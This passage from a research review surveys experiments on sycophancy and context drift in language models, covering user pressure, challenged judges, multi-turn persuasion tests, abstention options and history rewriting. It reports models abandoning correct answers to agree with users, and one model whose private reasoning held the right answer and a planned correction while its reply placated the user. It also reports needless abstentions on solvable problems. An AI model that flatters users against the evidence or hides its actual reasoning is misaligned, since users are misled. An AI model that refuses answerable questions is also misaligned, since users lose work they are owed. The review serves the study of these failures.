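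A random draw picked the wrong option before any model saw the question, and it stayed the same for all models and methods. The measure is the probability that remains on that option:

gap = P(wrong option | history and recovery method) − P(wrong option | clean context)

This gap is the shift defined at the start, applied to the answer the user advocated, so a positive gap means assimilation. Subtracting the clean value matters because models give some wrong options relatively high probability even without pressure. Shnaidman reads the probabilities of the option letters directly, so the results are not affected by chance differences between repeated answers, which complicate Geng and colleagues' figures on debates.

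In the simplest recovery method, the user asks the model to reset the conversation, ignore the earlier preference, and answer from factual knowledge. The table shows the average probability of the wrong option in the clean context, after the strongest pressure, and after the reset.

| Model | TruthfulQA: clean → pressure → reset | MMLU-Pro: clean → pressure → reset |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.17 → 0.90 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.93 → 0.73 |
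| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.10 → 0.93 → 0.11 | 0.08 → 0.97 → 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.08 → 0.93 → 0.11 | 0.08 → 0.96 → 0.36 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.11 → 0.83 → 0.35 | 0.09 → 0.92 → 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.13 → 0.85 → 0.07 | 0.09 → 0.97 → 0.27 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.15 → 0.86 → 0.63 | 0.10 → 0.89 → 0.83 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.09 → 0.24 → 0.10 | 0.08 → 0.68 → 0.35 |

Every model kept a large gap from its clean value on MMLU-Pro, the harder benchmark, while on TruthfulQA four of the seven returned close to that value or below it. Of the MMLU-Pro questions that Mistral had answered correctly in the clean context, it got 80% wrong after the pressure and the reset. For Qwen2.5 14B on TruthfulQA, the figure was 10%.

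Llama 3.1 overshot on TruthfulQA, giving the wrong option a lower probability than it did without any history. Schwarz and Bless's theory allows for this contrast when earlier material is excluded.

Shnaidman counts a pair as recovered only if it meets five conditions, including a gap of at most 0.025 in either direction and an accuracy no more than one point below the clean value.

| Recovery method | Earlier pressure in the input | Pairs recovered, of 14 |
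|---|---|---|
| Reset: the user asks the model to ignore the earlier preference | Kept | 2 |
| Retraction: the user admits that the earlier claim was wrong | Kept | 2 |
| System reset: the system instructions warn about user pressure | Kept | 2 |
| Self-verification: the model has to check the facts internally first | Kept | 3 |
| Neutral summary: a short note replaces the conversation | Replaced | 11 |
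| Reconstruction: a restated task excludes user claims | Replaced | 12 |
| Truncation: only the reset request and the question remain | Removed | 14 |
| Deletion: only the question remains | Removed | 14 |

Methods that removed the pressure usually met the standard, while instructions added to the history rarely did. However, deletion is guaranteed a perfect score because the remaining prompt is identical to the clean prompt. Truncation is more informative because it keeps the reset request, and its results show that the wording of this request alone hardly changes the answers.

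The user's claim also can't explain why the summary and the reconstruction failed, because neither text says which option the user favored. The new wording must have changed the answers enough to break one of the five conditions. Shnaidman wrote the summary in advance as a fixed text, whereas a summary written by a model might repeat the false claim.

The count of successes for the reset may also be too high. Based on the published gaps and accuracies, only one model-benchmark pair can meet all five conditions, Gemma 2 9B on TruthfulQA. The second success is probably Llama 3.1 on the same benchmark, but the reset overshot there, and the written rule excludes overshoots.

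Removing some of the user's claims partly restored the answers. Shnaidman took five pairs with large effects and cut the claims one by one, keeping the reset request at the end. The average gap was 0.462 with all three claims, 0.408 without the strongest, 0.278 without the two strongest, and 0.001 with none.

A model can also recover with the whole history in place if the prompt supplies the correct answer. When Shnaidman added "trusted evidence" built from the benchmark's answer key, accuracy rose from 37% to 93%, and the share of answers that followed the user's wrong option fell from 41% to 4%. This mostly measures whether a model can use an answer it is given, but it also shows that the model can still correct its answer after the earlier pressure.

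### What in the history causes the gap

In one control, a history of the same length with neutral reminders to be factual left an average gap of −0.007, so length alone doesn't explain the effect. The next table compares the pressure with single sentences that mention the wrong option. All conditions end with the same reset request, and the gaps are averages over the 14 pairs.

| Earlier material | Gap |
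|---|---|
| Three claims by the user | 0.303 |
| A remark that some people mention the option | 0.165 |
| A sentence calling the option unsupported or incorrect | 0.072 |
| A quoted user claim, with a warning not to treat it as evidence | 0.046 |

Even calling the option incorrect made the model more likely to choose it. Shnaidman correctly concludes that exposure alone doesn't explain the effect, but the comparison also varies the amount of material. The user makes three claims, each followed by an answer from the model, while each control has one sentence and an acknowledgment.

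A fairer comparison for the neutral remark is the history cut down to the mildest claim, that the wrong option might be the answer. That history kept 60% of the full gap, and the neutral remark, which gives no opinion from the user, kept 54%. The comparison is rough because the first figure comes from five pairs and the second from all 14, but a tentative opinion and a passing mention may have had similar effects.

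The model's own replies are another possible cause. Under pressure the models mostly chose the wrong option, so the history contains their wrong answers as well as the user's claims. Shnaidman says the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Kang's method of writing the model's replies into the history could separate them if the user pressed the same claims while the recorded replies stayed correct.

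Shnaidman found that the smallest Qwen model was drawn to the wrong answer's content rather than its letter, a question Kang's design left open. After the pressure and the reset, Shnaidman gave the model the same options with the letters shuffled. On TruthfulQA, it chose the wrong answer's old letter 22.8% of the time, close to the 22.4% expected by chance, but chose the wrong answer's text under its new letter 54.8% of the time. Results on MMLU-Pro were similar.

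### Challenging a judge after its verdict

A user can also object to a verdict after a model has compared two texts. In *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026), Dutta and Moharir had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each choose the better of two responses to a prompt, for 100 pairs. The study included a control that the Conversational Judgment Task lacks. An exact repeat changed 2 of the 200 verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none.

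The researchers then challenged the judges' verdicts, siding with the response that the judge had rejected. Each challenge expressed doubt, cited experts who disagreed, or gave reasons. The judges reversed 49% of their verdicts overall and 74% when the challenge cited experts. They reversed 75% of verdicts where the two judges had initially disagreed with each other, compared with 43% where they had agreed.

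Because every challenge favored the rejected response, any reversal counts as movement toward the challenger's choice. A judge that gives way whenever someone questions it looks exactly like one that adopts the challenger's view. Dutta and Moharir therefore ran a second test in which they chose the challenger's preferred response, the target, independently of the verdict. In about half the cases, the challenger now favored the response that the judge had already chosen. They measured two things:

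reversal rate = P(verdict changes after the challenge)

steering = P(verdict matches target | challenge) − P(verdict matches target | neutral request)

Suppose a judge changes its verdict with probability a when the challenger opposes that verdict and b when the challenger supports it. If the two cases are equally common and a neutral request changes nothing, the reversal rate is (a + b)/2 and steering is (a − b)/2. If the judge follows the challenger, a is high and b is zero, but if it is merely unsteady, a and b are equal and steering is zero however often it reverses.

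The reversal rate was 0.194 and steering was −0.018. With the study's exact proportions, a is about 0.18 and b is about 0.21. So the judges abandoned a verdict about as often when the challenger supported it as when the challenger opposed it, with no sign of net movement toward the target.

The results of the two tests are hard to reconcile, though. Opposing challenges reversed 49% of verdicts in the first test. At that rate, the opposing half of the second test should alone produce an overall reversal rate of at least 24%. Something besides the choice of target must have differed, such as the wording or the pairs. The challenges that cite experts may also have confused the judges in the second test, because telling a judge that experts disagree makes little sense when the message then favors the judge's own choice.

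In the first test, the judges reversed 54% of their wrong verdicts and 45% of their right ones, with human preferences as the standard. Dutta and Moharir report that 64% of the reversals were harmful. This happened even though the judges reversed wrong verdicts at a higher rate, because 68% of the verdicts were right to begin with.

Over a sequence of challenges to 59 verdicts, the share that differed from the original rose and then fell. It was 10.2% after an expression of doubt, 39.0% after the appeal to experts, and 18.6% after the reasons that followed, by which point some judges had returned to their first verdict.

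### Separating sycophancy from the pull of a mention

Sycophancy is agreeing with the user against the evidence. To measure it, an experiment has to subtract the effect the same words would have if they weren't the user's opinion. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, using 13 versions of open models from five families. They placed one sentence before a multiple-choice question. The sentence either gave the user's opinion ("I think the answer is B"), attributed the same claim to a professor or a stranger, or mentioned B without saying it was correct ("One of the listed options is B").

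They measured the effect as a push, or how much of its lead the model's own answer loses:

lead = log P(own answer) − log P(suggested answer)

push = lead without the sentence − lead with it

Suppose one model prefers its own answer by 10 to 1 and another by 100 to 1, and a suggestion divides both odds by 20. Only the first model switches, even though the suggestion changed both models' odds by the same factor. The flip rate would make the second model look more resistant to the suggestion, when it was only more confident at the start.

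Merely mentioning the option had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement, and between a third and three quarters of the effect of a user's insistence. So a test that compares a user's claim only with a fresh context can overstate sycophancy, because the effect it measures can come largely from mentioning the option.

After Yao and colleagues subtracted the effect of the mention itself, the user's opinion, like a professor's, divided the odds by a further factor of about three in base models, which have only learned to continue text. In three of the families, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant raised this factor to roughly 7 to 55. In the Llama 3.1 family, that training changed it little.

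A stricter comparison replaces the user with someone else who holds the same opinion. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, asked models for the probability of an outcome X given some evidence E under three conditions: with no opinion, with a third party who predicts X, and with a user who predicts X. The extra effect of the user is then

P(X | E, user predicts X) − P(X | E, third party predicts X)

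Atwell and colleagues compared how far models shift toward an opinion when the user holds it with how far they shift when the user attributes it to someone else. They used questions without certain answers, such as how a negotiation will end or whether an action is immoral. The difference between the two shifts excludes the effect of mentioning the opinion and whatever evidence any person's opinion provides. It may slightly understate the user's effect because, as they note, a user who cites only one outside opinion may seem to share it. Models still shifted further toward the user's own opinion.

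### Insistence as weak evidence

On the opposing reading, a model that moves toward a user's claim is doing roughly what it should, because people are right more often than chance and their opinions therefore carry information. Suppose a model's answers are right 90% of the time, and users are three times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one. An objection then lowers the odds that the answer is right from 9:1 to 3:1, or from 90% to 75%, so the model should become less confident but keep its answer.

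If the model is right only 70% of the time, the same objection lowers the odds that its answer is correct from 7:3 to 7:9, and it should switch. The models in the Conversational Judgment Task averaged 57% to 75% accuracy when judging statements, so some of their reversals might be defensible. Rabbani and colleagues argue that a judge should not change a correct answer to a factual question when the objection offers no evidence, but only the experimenter knows that the answer is correct. The near-total reversals are harder to defend, because even a weak model should be sure of some answers and keep those.

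Yao and colleagues test whether models treat a user's claim as evidence, which should overturn loosely held answers before firmly held ones. They put "I think the answer is B" in a second message, after the model had answered correctly. The assistant models switched to the named option on 61% to 100% of questions, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. The OLMo-2 family gave up all of its firmest answers, and two other assistants gave up nearly all of theirs, which Yao and colleagues call compliance. Another assistant, Qwen2.5 7B, fit the pattern expected of evidence more closely, switching on nearly all of its loosest answers and about a quarter of its firmest.

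A user who asks a model to ignore a preference may still hold it, so some evidence remains after a reset. In Shnaidman's retraction, the user admits that the claim was wrong, so the model should no longer have a reason to favor it. Yet only 2 of the 14 pairs recovered, or 3 under a looser standard. These counts don't show how far the other pairs were from the standard. Some may have narrowly missed it, or put less probability on the retracted option than before, which would be reasonable. The second and third claims also add little evidence to the first, because a user who sincerely believes a wrong answer will repeat it when asked again.

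In the post-verdict study's counterbalanced test, the response the challenger preferred did not gain, as it should have if the judges had treated that preference as evidence. This rules out that explanation, but the judges might still have treated the challenge itself as evidence that something was wrong.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) defends a form of the opposing reading with tests on newer models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers attributed the same false claim to different sources. Models followed an expert or a textbook far more often than they followed the user, and they followed the user somewhat more often than an unnamed third party. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user.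 Each wrong answer came from the user in one version of the test and from the source in another, so the answers themselves can't explain the preference.

They also gave a source a stated accuracy of 20%, 50% or 90%, and models followed it more often as the figure rose. Some of this increase is clearly justified. With ten options and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, a source that is right 90% of the time is 81 times as likely to name a given option when that option is correct as when a particular other option is, so a model that favors its own answer over the source's by 20 to 1 should switch. For a source that is right 20% of the time, the ratio is only 2.25, and the same model should keep its answer.

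Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the models deferred to please the user. In one condition, the user would see the answer and could respond, while in the other only a private grader would see it. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both. They also checked that the models understood the difference and could act on it. So trying to win the user's approval doesn't seem necessary for this kind of deference, at least when the claim comes with the question and the model replies with one letter.

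Shapira and colleagues still call it a failure when a model gives an unsupported claim more weight than it deserves, but they add that reducing this deference has a drawback. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 78%. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the rates were 27% and 98%. Half of these suggestions correctly answered questions the model had got wrong, so Opus 5 also missed useful corrections. Instructions against sycophancy made models less likely to adopt both correct and incorrect suggestions.

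The same link appeared in the weights of two smaller open models. In each case, 1,000 of the model's billions of weights were chosen only for their role in agreeing with users. Setting them to zero also made the model less responsive to credible sources, but hardly changed its performance on unrelated tasks.

### Up to 25 turns of pressure on 2026 models

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) ran the longest test of recent models. Another model played a user who was confident and wrong, writing each message in response to the tested model's last reply, for up to 25 turns. Of the 200 conversations with each tested model, half began with a question that assumes something false, such as that stoplights detect cars by weight, and half began with a request for advice that assumes a stereotype. A conversation ended when the tested model asserted the false belief as a general truth. The table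 gives the percentage of conversations that had ended this way by turn 5 and by turn 25.

| Model | False assumptions: turn 5 → turn 25 | Stereotypes: turn 5 → turn 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 → 97 | 41 → 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 → 92 | 30 → 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 → 74 | 9 → 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 → 65 | 0 → 20 |

The figures for false assumptions include the 2% to 8% of questions where the model's first reply failed to state the correct position. Claude Sonnet 5 also played the user and judged the replies, which may bias its own score. A human annotator agreed with its verdicts on 88% of a sample.

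The percentages can only rise with more turns, because each conversation stops at the first collapse. A model that gave in at turn 12 might have corrected itself at turn 13, as some judges in the post-verdict study did when they returned to their first verdict. So the 97% figure means that Gemini gave in at some point in nearly every conversation, not that 97% of its answers would be wrong after 25 turns.

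The user's way of arguing mattered as well as the length of the argument. When DeepSeek V4 Pro was tested on the false assumptions, 50% of conversations had collapsed by turn 5 with the adaptive user, compared with 20% when the user followed a fixed script. The adaptive user may have made better arguments, so part of this difference could be persuasion of the kind that debates produce. But the models' positions weakened most often after emotional appeals, which provide no evidence about factual matters such as how stoplights work. This happened in 44% of turns, compared with 20% to 26% for other tactics. However, the simulated user chose its own tactics and may have turned to emotional appeals when the model's position was already weakening.

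The models' written reasoning suggests that many of them still had the right answer when they gave in. In the stoplight conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to correct the user, but the reply left the correction out. For false assumptions, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% of Claude Sonnet 5's collapses and 83% of Gemini's and DeepSeek's. This looks more like placating the user than anything in the private-grader test did. The two results are compatible if, as Yao and colleagues argue, following a claim in the question and giving in to an objection after answering have different origins. In their models, the tendency to follow a claim in the question was present before assistant training, while giving in to objections mostly appeared with it.

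Tang and colleagues did not run a comparison in which the user discussed the same topic for 25 turns without pressing a view. In *Unsupported-Belief Reinforcement as a Reproducible Failure Boundary in Multi-Turn Conversational Systems*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues ran a smaller pilot comparing ways to limit the effect. It used 12-turn conversations with nine simulated users who held unsupported beliefs. Periodic reminders to stay grounded lowered the model's endorsement of those beliefs by 0.55 points on a scale from −1 to 4. A single safety instruction did about as well, though with nine users the pilot could easily have missed a difference between the two.

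## Filter questions and an "unknown" answer

Most of the experiments so far required the model to give a verdict, even when it had no basis for one. Kang's model, for example, could answer only A or B. Survey researchers have the same problem with people who have never thought about an issue, so they let respondents decline to answer.

### Three forms of one question

Take again the claim that a town's buses lost passengers because fares went up. A researcher can ask about it in three ways:

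1. With a full filter: "Do you know enough about the town's buses to judge why they lost passengers?" Only respondents who say yes then judge the claim.
2. With a "don't know" option: "Is the claim valid or not valid, or don't you know?"
3. With neither: "Is the claim valid or not valid?" An interviewer records "don't know" only if the respondent volunteers it.

One person may answer "don't know" because they know nothing about the buses, and another because they have studied the passenger counts and concluded that the counts can't show whether fares were the cause. The second person is certain about what the evidence shows. Opinion surveys can mostly ignore this distinction, but it matters a great deal in the experiments on models.

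### Opinions about a law that did not exist

George Bishop, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, asked people whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which never existed, should be repealed. One third of respondents gave a firm opinion, according to the University of Cincinnati's *Vanity Fair* (2019), a short notice about a magazine story that retold the experiment. Schuman and Presser asked about two real bills so obscure that hardly anyone could have heard of them, and around a third of respondents took a side on each.

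Smith, in *Educated Don't Knows*, points out that the correct rate of "don't know" on such questions is 100%. The actual rate is lower because some people confuse the law with a real one, guess what it might be about, or want to hide that they haven't heard of it. The rate came closer to 100% when the question offered "no opinion" as an option. For the Public Affairs Act with this option, Smith reports a ratio of 0.84 and a difference of −1.2 points between the most and least educated, which fits shares of about 6% and 7.5%. These are presumably the people who still gave an opinion, since far more must have declined.

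In *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986) asked Americans about three invented issues in a split-ballot experiment. They concluded that people offer opinions on such issues largely because the form of the question and the way interviewers handle a "don't know" put pressure on them to answer. In *Fictitious issues revisited*, Sturgis and Smith (2010) found that a significant minority of the British public would also evaluate policies that did not exist.

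People without a view of their own may form one from whatever information the question contains. The Huffington Post's *Americans Want To Repeal What?* describes a repeat of Bishop's question with the polling firm YouGov. When respondents were told that President Obama supported repealing the act, Republicans were more than ten times as likely as Democrats to disagree with him. A party label is a reasonable basis for a guess, but these respondents could have had no other. Answers like theirs should therefore be especially open to context effects.

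### Whether filtering changes the balance of opinion

A filter lowers the number of answers, but it changes the balance among the remaining answers only if the people who drop out would have answered differently from those who stay. Schuman and Presser concluded that this happens only occasionally. Van de Maat (2019) tested it again in *Public opinion without opinions*, using 29,333 members of a Dutch online panel.

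The panel members answered 17 questions in one of seven forms. The strong filter asked whether they had heard or read enough to have an opinion, and the weak filter asked only whether they had one. Some forms listed "don't know" as an answer, while others only let people skip the question. The table shows the average share who gave no opinion.

| | "Don't know" listed | Skipping allowed |
|---|---|---|
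| Strong filter | 11% | 7% |
| Weak filter | 9% | 6% |
| No filter | 8% | 1% |

The seventh group had to answer every question. These figures are low compared with earlier studies, in which a filter typically removed about 20% of respondents. This may be because the panel consists of people who signed up to answer surveys about current affairs.

On questions with two possible answers, the same side had the majority in all seven groups. For instance, between 72% and 80% opposed returning from the euro to the guilder. Van de Maat treats such differences as unimportant, which is reasonable for a poll meant to find the majority view. But with about 4,000 people in each group, an 8-point range is too wide to be chance. It is also about as large as many of the context effects in this field, so a researcher measuring a shift of a few points can't assume that the form of the question makes no difference.

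The filter and the "don't know" option also identified different people. On the first question, about income differences, 17% to 19% failed the strong filter, but only 1% chose "don't know" without a filter. On a question about pension fund deficits, 30% chose "don't know" without a filter, but the strong filter screened out only 12% when skipping was allowed.

The filters excluded the most people at the start of the questionnaire. By the third question, about euthanasia, the strong filter excluded only 2% to 3% of respondents. The questions also differed in topic, so their position may not explain the drop, but van de Maat suggests that respondents were learning how the format worked. Members of online panels sometimes learn that saying no to a filter shortens the survey, and then say no more often. A person's answer to a filter question can therefore depend on what came before it.

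### An "Unknown" option for models

In the 2026 version of *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues ran the equivalent of a split-ballot experiment on three models. They used 500 problems each from FLD, a collection of artificial logic puzzles, and FOLIO, a collection of logic problems in ordinary language. Each problem gives some facts and a hypothesis, and the facts always settle whether the hypothesis is true or false. The model reasoned in writing, then chose its final answer from "True" and "False" in one version and from "True", "False" and "Unknown" ("Uncertain" for FOLIO) in the other.

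All figures in the table are percentages. The last column is calculated from the two columns before it and does not appear in the paper. DeepSeek, for example, gave a verdict on 57.6% of the FLD problems and was right on 53.0% of all FLD problems, so 92% of its verdicts were right.

| Model and problems | Right, two options | Right, three options | "Unknown" | Right when it gave a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
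| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4 | 53.0 | 42.4 | 92 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9 | 23.2 | 69.4 | 76 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5 | 54.1 | 38.6 | 88 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0 | 75.4 | 19.4 | 94 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2 | 72.0 | 22.2 | 93 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0 | 79.2 | 15.4 | 94 |

On average, the models answered "Unknown" to 34.5% of these solvable problems, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. The same option lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points on ordinary multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and other subjects.

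Replacing "Unknown" with "Indeterminate" or "I don't know" made no significant difference, and replacing it with a random word mostly made none either. When the options were "True," "False" and "Cerulean," the models chose "Cerulean" nearly as often as they had chosen "Unknown." The largest change from any random word was 6.2 points. One model wrote that it would use the random word as a placeholder for uncertainty. Moving the option to another place in the list changed how often the models chose it by at most 4.1 points, a much weaker position effect than Kang's letters suggest for yes-or-no questions.

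Ling and colleagues' prompts don't establish their conclusion that an extra option triggers the abstentions, whatever the option means. When they added the third option, they also changed the instruction to ask whether the hypothesis was true, false or undetermined, and they kept that instruction in the versions with random words. A model given the options "True," "False" and "Cerulean" can easily infer from the instruction that "Cerulean" stands for "undetermined." A better test would add the random word without changing the instruction.

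### What the models would have answered

The fall in accuracy looks worse than it is, because an "Unknown" on a solvable problem counts as an error. In all six rows of the table, the verdicts the models did give were more often right when they could also answer "Unknown", which is what a useful filter should achieve.

The averages also allow a rough estimate of how accurate the models' verdicts would have been on the problems where they abstained. If the third option only turned some verdicts into "Unknown," it removed 34.5 of every 100 verdicts. Of those, 19.8 (57%) were correct, which is only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing between true and false.

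Ling and colleagues tested this more directly by asking the models again without the "Unknown" option. On average, 66% of the new answers were right, with results ranging from 52.5% for GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, which is no better than chance, to 83.4%. But they asked in the same conversation, after the model's own reasoning and its "Unknown" answer. They also told the model to pay more attention and said that the problem could be solved by reasoning. The model therefore had a second attempt and a hint, so the 66% doesn't show what it would have answered in a fresh context.

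The researchers convert such figures into the share of abstentions where the model really had the answer. If it knows the answer with probability k and otherwise guesses, then

P(correct) = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2 × P(correct) − 1

Using 66% gives a k of 0.32. They call this a lower bound, but using the 57% from the fresh-context results gives only about 0.15. The true share of needless abstentions may lie between these values, or outside them if the models' guesses are better or worse than a coin toss.

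### Whether "unknown" reports uncertainty

In a logic problem, "Unknown" means that the facts don't settle the hypothesis. In one of the paper's examples, the premises imply that Jack is human and that he is either a human or a phone, and the hypothesis is that he is a thing and an iPhone. GPT-5.4-nano missed that being human rules out being a phone. It reasoned that nothing in the premises forces Jack to be an iPhone, and answered "Uncertain." Ling and colleagues interpret this as the model refuting the hypothesis but failing to report that it was false. But the model had argued only that the hypothesis doesn't follow from the premises, not that it is false, so "Uncertain" was consistent with its mistaken reasoning.

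With only two options, the same incomplete reasoning would probably lead the model to "False," which happens to be correct. Some of the accuracy in the two-option version may therefore come from correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. The two-option prompt also implies that the facts settle the problem.

This also affects how to interpret the models' explanations. When asked why they had abstained, the models answered in 94.6% to 100% of cases that the problem could not be solved from the information given. The researchers interpret this as a failure of self-knowledge, but one would equally expect this answer from a model that had wrongly concluded that the information was insufficient and whose reasoning was still in the conversation.

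Other results are at least partly consistent with the models being uncertain. The models abstained more often on puzzles that needed more steps, although the abstention rate could exceed 20% even on puzzles that needed only one to three. When asked three more times about problems where they had abstained, they abstained all three times on 66% of them. Ling and colleagues rightly say that this rules out random noise, but real uncertainty about particular problems would be just as persistent.

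Training also affects how often a model answers "Unknown". In the two smaller of four Gemma models, the versions trained to follow instructions chose it more often than the base versions, even though they also solved more problems. In the two larger models, this gap nearly closed.

The most useful comparison is with 600 problems that the facts really do leave open. On those, the models chose "Unknown" 85.1% of the time, against 34.5% on the solvable ones. The answer therefore carries information, but how much to rely on it depends on the mix of problems. If half of them are open, an "Unknown" is right about 71% of the time:

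0.851 / (0.851 + 0.345) = 0.71

If only one in ten is open, the figure drops to about 22%. The exact rates may not apply to the public versions of these models, because a partner company ran the models on its own hardware, where the researchers say the models performed very differently.

### Abstaining when there is no right answer

Models often fail to abstain when the question doesn't mention that option. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and some lack a necessary detail, such as the dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine. The models answered in their own words, and another model judged whether they had avoided a definite answer. Its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

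The 20 models tested, which date from 2025 or earlier, abstained almost every time on one set of questions that nobody can answer, and almost never on a set of medical cases with missing information. Size hardly mattered; Llama 3.1 abstained about as well with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning were, on average, 24% worse at abstaining than the models they came from. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite answer.

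Adding instructions that described when not to answer made the models abstain more often, with few additional needless abstentions. The same model can therefore look overconfident or overcautious depending on whether the prompt gives it the option to abstain. Similarly, some people gave opinions on the Public Affairs Act only when "no opinion" was not offered as an answer.

Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, always included an option to abstain and varied whether the correct answer was available. Their benchmark, ArcticAbstain, has 194 multiple-choice questions based on findings from Arctic research. Every question offers four answers and "I abstain from answering." One version includes the correct answer among the four, and the other replaces it with another wrong answer. Eight recent models answered each version three times.

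The second column shows how often each model abstained. The third estimates, from the published rates, how many of each model's answers were right when a right answer was available.

| Model | Abstained: answer present → absent | Right, of answers given |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% → 74.1% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% → 51.0% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% → 47.5% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% → 46.9% | 70% |
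| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% → 10.3% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% → 8.6% | 60% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% → 2.1% | 58% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% → 1.5% | 52% |

Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5.05 points on average, and after correction for multiple tests the increase was significant only for Astra and Fable 5.1. A small increase is not always a fault, because a model that can't identify the right answer also can't detect its absence. It is therefore fairer to compare the increase with the share of questions the model got right. Astra chose the correct answer in about 34% of cases when it was available, and its abstention rate rose by 11 points when it was removed. If its other responses stayed the same, Astra abstained on about a third of the questions it had been getting right and picked a wrong answer on the rest. Terra had been right about half the time, and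 on the same assumption it abstained on only 3% of those questions.

Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as false when the correct answer is among the options. Astra did badly by that standard, but when it answered, it was nearly always right. Terra answered everything and was wrong about half the time. The benchmark has no version without the abstention option, so it can't show what Astra would have answered on the 63% of questions where it abstained. Models both wrote and validated the questions, and no expert has checked them.

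### Filters as a remedy for drift

The best argument for using a filter to limit drift is that history changes uncertain judgments most. In Temkit's data, the effect was more than twice as large on items where the model's fresh-context answers were divided. If a model could decline exactly those items, its remaining verdicts should be steadier. The results on logic problems and Arctic research give this some support, because the verdicts that remained after models declined some items were often more accurate. Neither experiment tested whether these verdicts were also more stable after a long conversation.

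A filter's effect depends heavily on the model. It would remove nearly two thirds of Astra's Arctic questions and none of Terra's, although Terra has at least as much reason to decline. A researcher can instead ask for a verdict several times in fresh contexts and set aside the claims on which the answers disagree. This method doesn't depend on how readily the model admits ignorance, but it fails when the model is consistently wrong.

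Conversation history may also affect the filter answer, which is meant to control for history's effect. The instructions in AbstentionBench show that earlier text in the input can change how readily a model abstains, although an instruction to abstain is a legitimate reason to do so. Ordinary history might have a similar effect. After a series of its own "unknown" replies, a model might abstain more readily or become more willing to give a verdict, and the findings on earlier verdicts don't clearly predict which. If history changes which claims pass the filter, the verdicts before and after that history no longer cover the same claims.

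None of the experiments described here varies the filter and the history together. A rise in "unknown" answers after fifty turns could therefore mean that the model has become less certain, or only more reluctant to commit to an answer. Asking the filter question in a fresh context at least fixes the set of claims before the history can affect it, but it also keeps claims that the conversation has given the model good reason to doubt.

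## Removing, shortening or rewriting the history

Another approach is to delete, shorten or rewrite the history before asking the question, whereas a filter leaves the history in place and lets the model decline to answer. Changing the history can remove information the question depends on. Most experiments on this approach measure whether it raises or lowers task accuracy, such as whether a program works. They don't directly measure drift in the model's judgment of a fixed claim.

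### Replacing the model's own replies

Shnaidman's experiment on user pressure couldn't separate the effect of the user's messages from the effect of the model's own replies. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept every user message and replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged."

The researchers used 627 tasks of six kinds, including math problems, database queries and calls to software tools. The model got each task either in a single message or piece by piece from a simulated user over several turns. All five models scored lower when the task came in pieces, with losses ranging from 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.224 for Qwen3-14B on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then replayed 2,973 of the piecemeal conversations with the neutral replies and had the same model write the final answer again.

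Removing the models' own replies from the history raised the average score only from 0.550 to 0.577, but the effect varied by task. Scores rose by 0.223 on tool calls and fell by 0.133 on programming. This may be because a model can build on an earlier draft of a program, while an earlier tool call with guessed values mostly misleads it. Four of the five models improved, while DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149.

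On tasks scored as right or wrong, the neutral replies corrected 50.9% of the wrong answers and made 14.7% of the right answers wrong. These percentages overstate the benefit because more answers were right to begin with. Overall, 303 answers became right and 195 became wrong, a net gain of 108 out of 1,924.

Some answers would also change if the model simply answered again, so Li and colleagues compared the neutral replies with a rerun of the original history. On 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, the neutral replies scored 0.358 higher, so rerunning doesn't explain the gain. But these were conversations in which the piecemeal version had already done worse, and the typical gain is much smaller. Shortening the replies doesn't explain the gain either. On 264 conversations, the score rose by 0.069 with a single "Acknowledged" and by 0.068 when the word was repeated to match the length of the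 original reply.

The researchers also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement raised the score. But each conversation had about six replies to try, which gives chance many opportunities. If a plain rerun fixed a bad answer 10% of the time, six independent reruns would fix it at least once in 47% of conversations:

1 − 0.9⁶ = 0.47

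A fairer test compared 219 single-reply replacements with reruns that kept the original reply. The replacement did better in 57 cases, worse in 35 and the same in 127. Individual replies therefore matter, but there is no known way to identify the harmful ones in advance. A reply's distance from the final question had almost no relation to its effect, and Li and colleagues could identify the influential replies only by scoring the final answers.

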